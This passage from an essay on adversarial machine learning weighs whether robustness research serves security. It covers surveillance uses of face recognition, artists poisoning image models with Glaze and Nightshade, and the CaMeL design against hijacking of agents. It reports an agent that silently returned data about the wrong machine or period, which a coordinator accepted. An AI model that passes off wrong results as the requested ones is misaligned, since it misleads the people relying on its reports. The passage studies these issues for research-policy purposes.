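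Schwinn and colleagues partly agree. They see the main aim of robustness research as long-term understanding rather than protecting systems now in use, and an unrealistically strong attacker can be the most informative for that aim. If both groups are right, researchers should say which aim they are pursuing. Many papers would then no longer count as security research, and giving security priority would mean redirecting some existing work before adding more.

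### When the attacker has a good cause

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that securing a system can entrench surveillance, because the people attacking it may not be criminals. A face recognition system that can identify a bank robber in a mask can also identify a protester in one. They imagine a state that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters, who are worse off each time the system becomes more robust. The protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. They then try clothing and later glasses that confuse the software, and the state eventually identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

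Defences can also block people who are investigating a system. Someone who suspects that a company used their photograph to build a face recognition system could check with membership inference, and might use the result in court. A model that resists such tests protects the privacy of everyone in the training data, but also makes it harder for that person to sue the company.

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors turn away customers with poor human rights records and refuse to harden systems against protesters. They also suggest building in features that record how customers use a system or switch it off if they misuse it. They admit that similar voluntary measures have had limited success against abuse of commercial spyware. Researchers who publish a method openly have even less control over who uses it, and the same method may help both a hospital and a secret police force.

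Artists have used attacks on models to protect their work. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024. Glaze alters pictures slightly so that a model trained on them fails to learn the artist's style. Nightshade goes further and poisons the model, which learns false associations if it is trained on enough altered pictures. In the field's usual terms the artist is the attacker, though many artists would say that the AI company attacked first by training on their work without permission. The company also has the advantage of moving second, because an artist cannot take back pictures that are already online. Schwinn and colleagues cite research that broke seemingly reliable protections for art.

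These cases count against only some defences. An email assistant that resists hijacking protects the person who uses it, whereas a more robust face recognition system mainly protects its operator from people who never agreed to its use. If a threat model named the people a system affects as well as its attacker, reviewers and funders could at least see this difference.

### Whether to leave security to specialists

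Others think that security should be left to specialists who protect whole systems, and that machine learning researchers in general should continue their own work. CaMeL gives this view some support, because most of its protection comes from ordinary software and uses ideas from computer security that long predate language models. Losing their banks hurt spam sellers more than better filters did, and Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses can manage without robust models. If all machine learning researchers took up security, many would probably write more papers about altered images.

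But the specialists still depend on the model. With the same multi-CaMeL software around them, GPT-5.5 completed 66 percent of the harmless tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 25 percent. Better planning makes the secure design practical, and planning is a machine learning problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw another machine learning problem in a second set of tasks, on industrial maintenance. An agent that could not find the data it had been asked for returned data about a different machine or period, and the coordinator continued without detecting the error.

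Security specialists cannot change how a model processes text. CaMeL works around the fact that models take in instructions and untrusted text together, but only people who design and train models can find out whether a model could keep the two separate by itself. Most other machine learning researchers could make a smaller contribution. For example, a team that reports a more capable agent could also test it inside a secure design and publish both scores.
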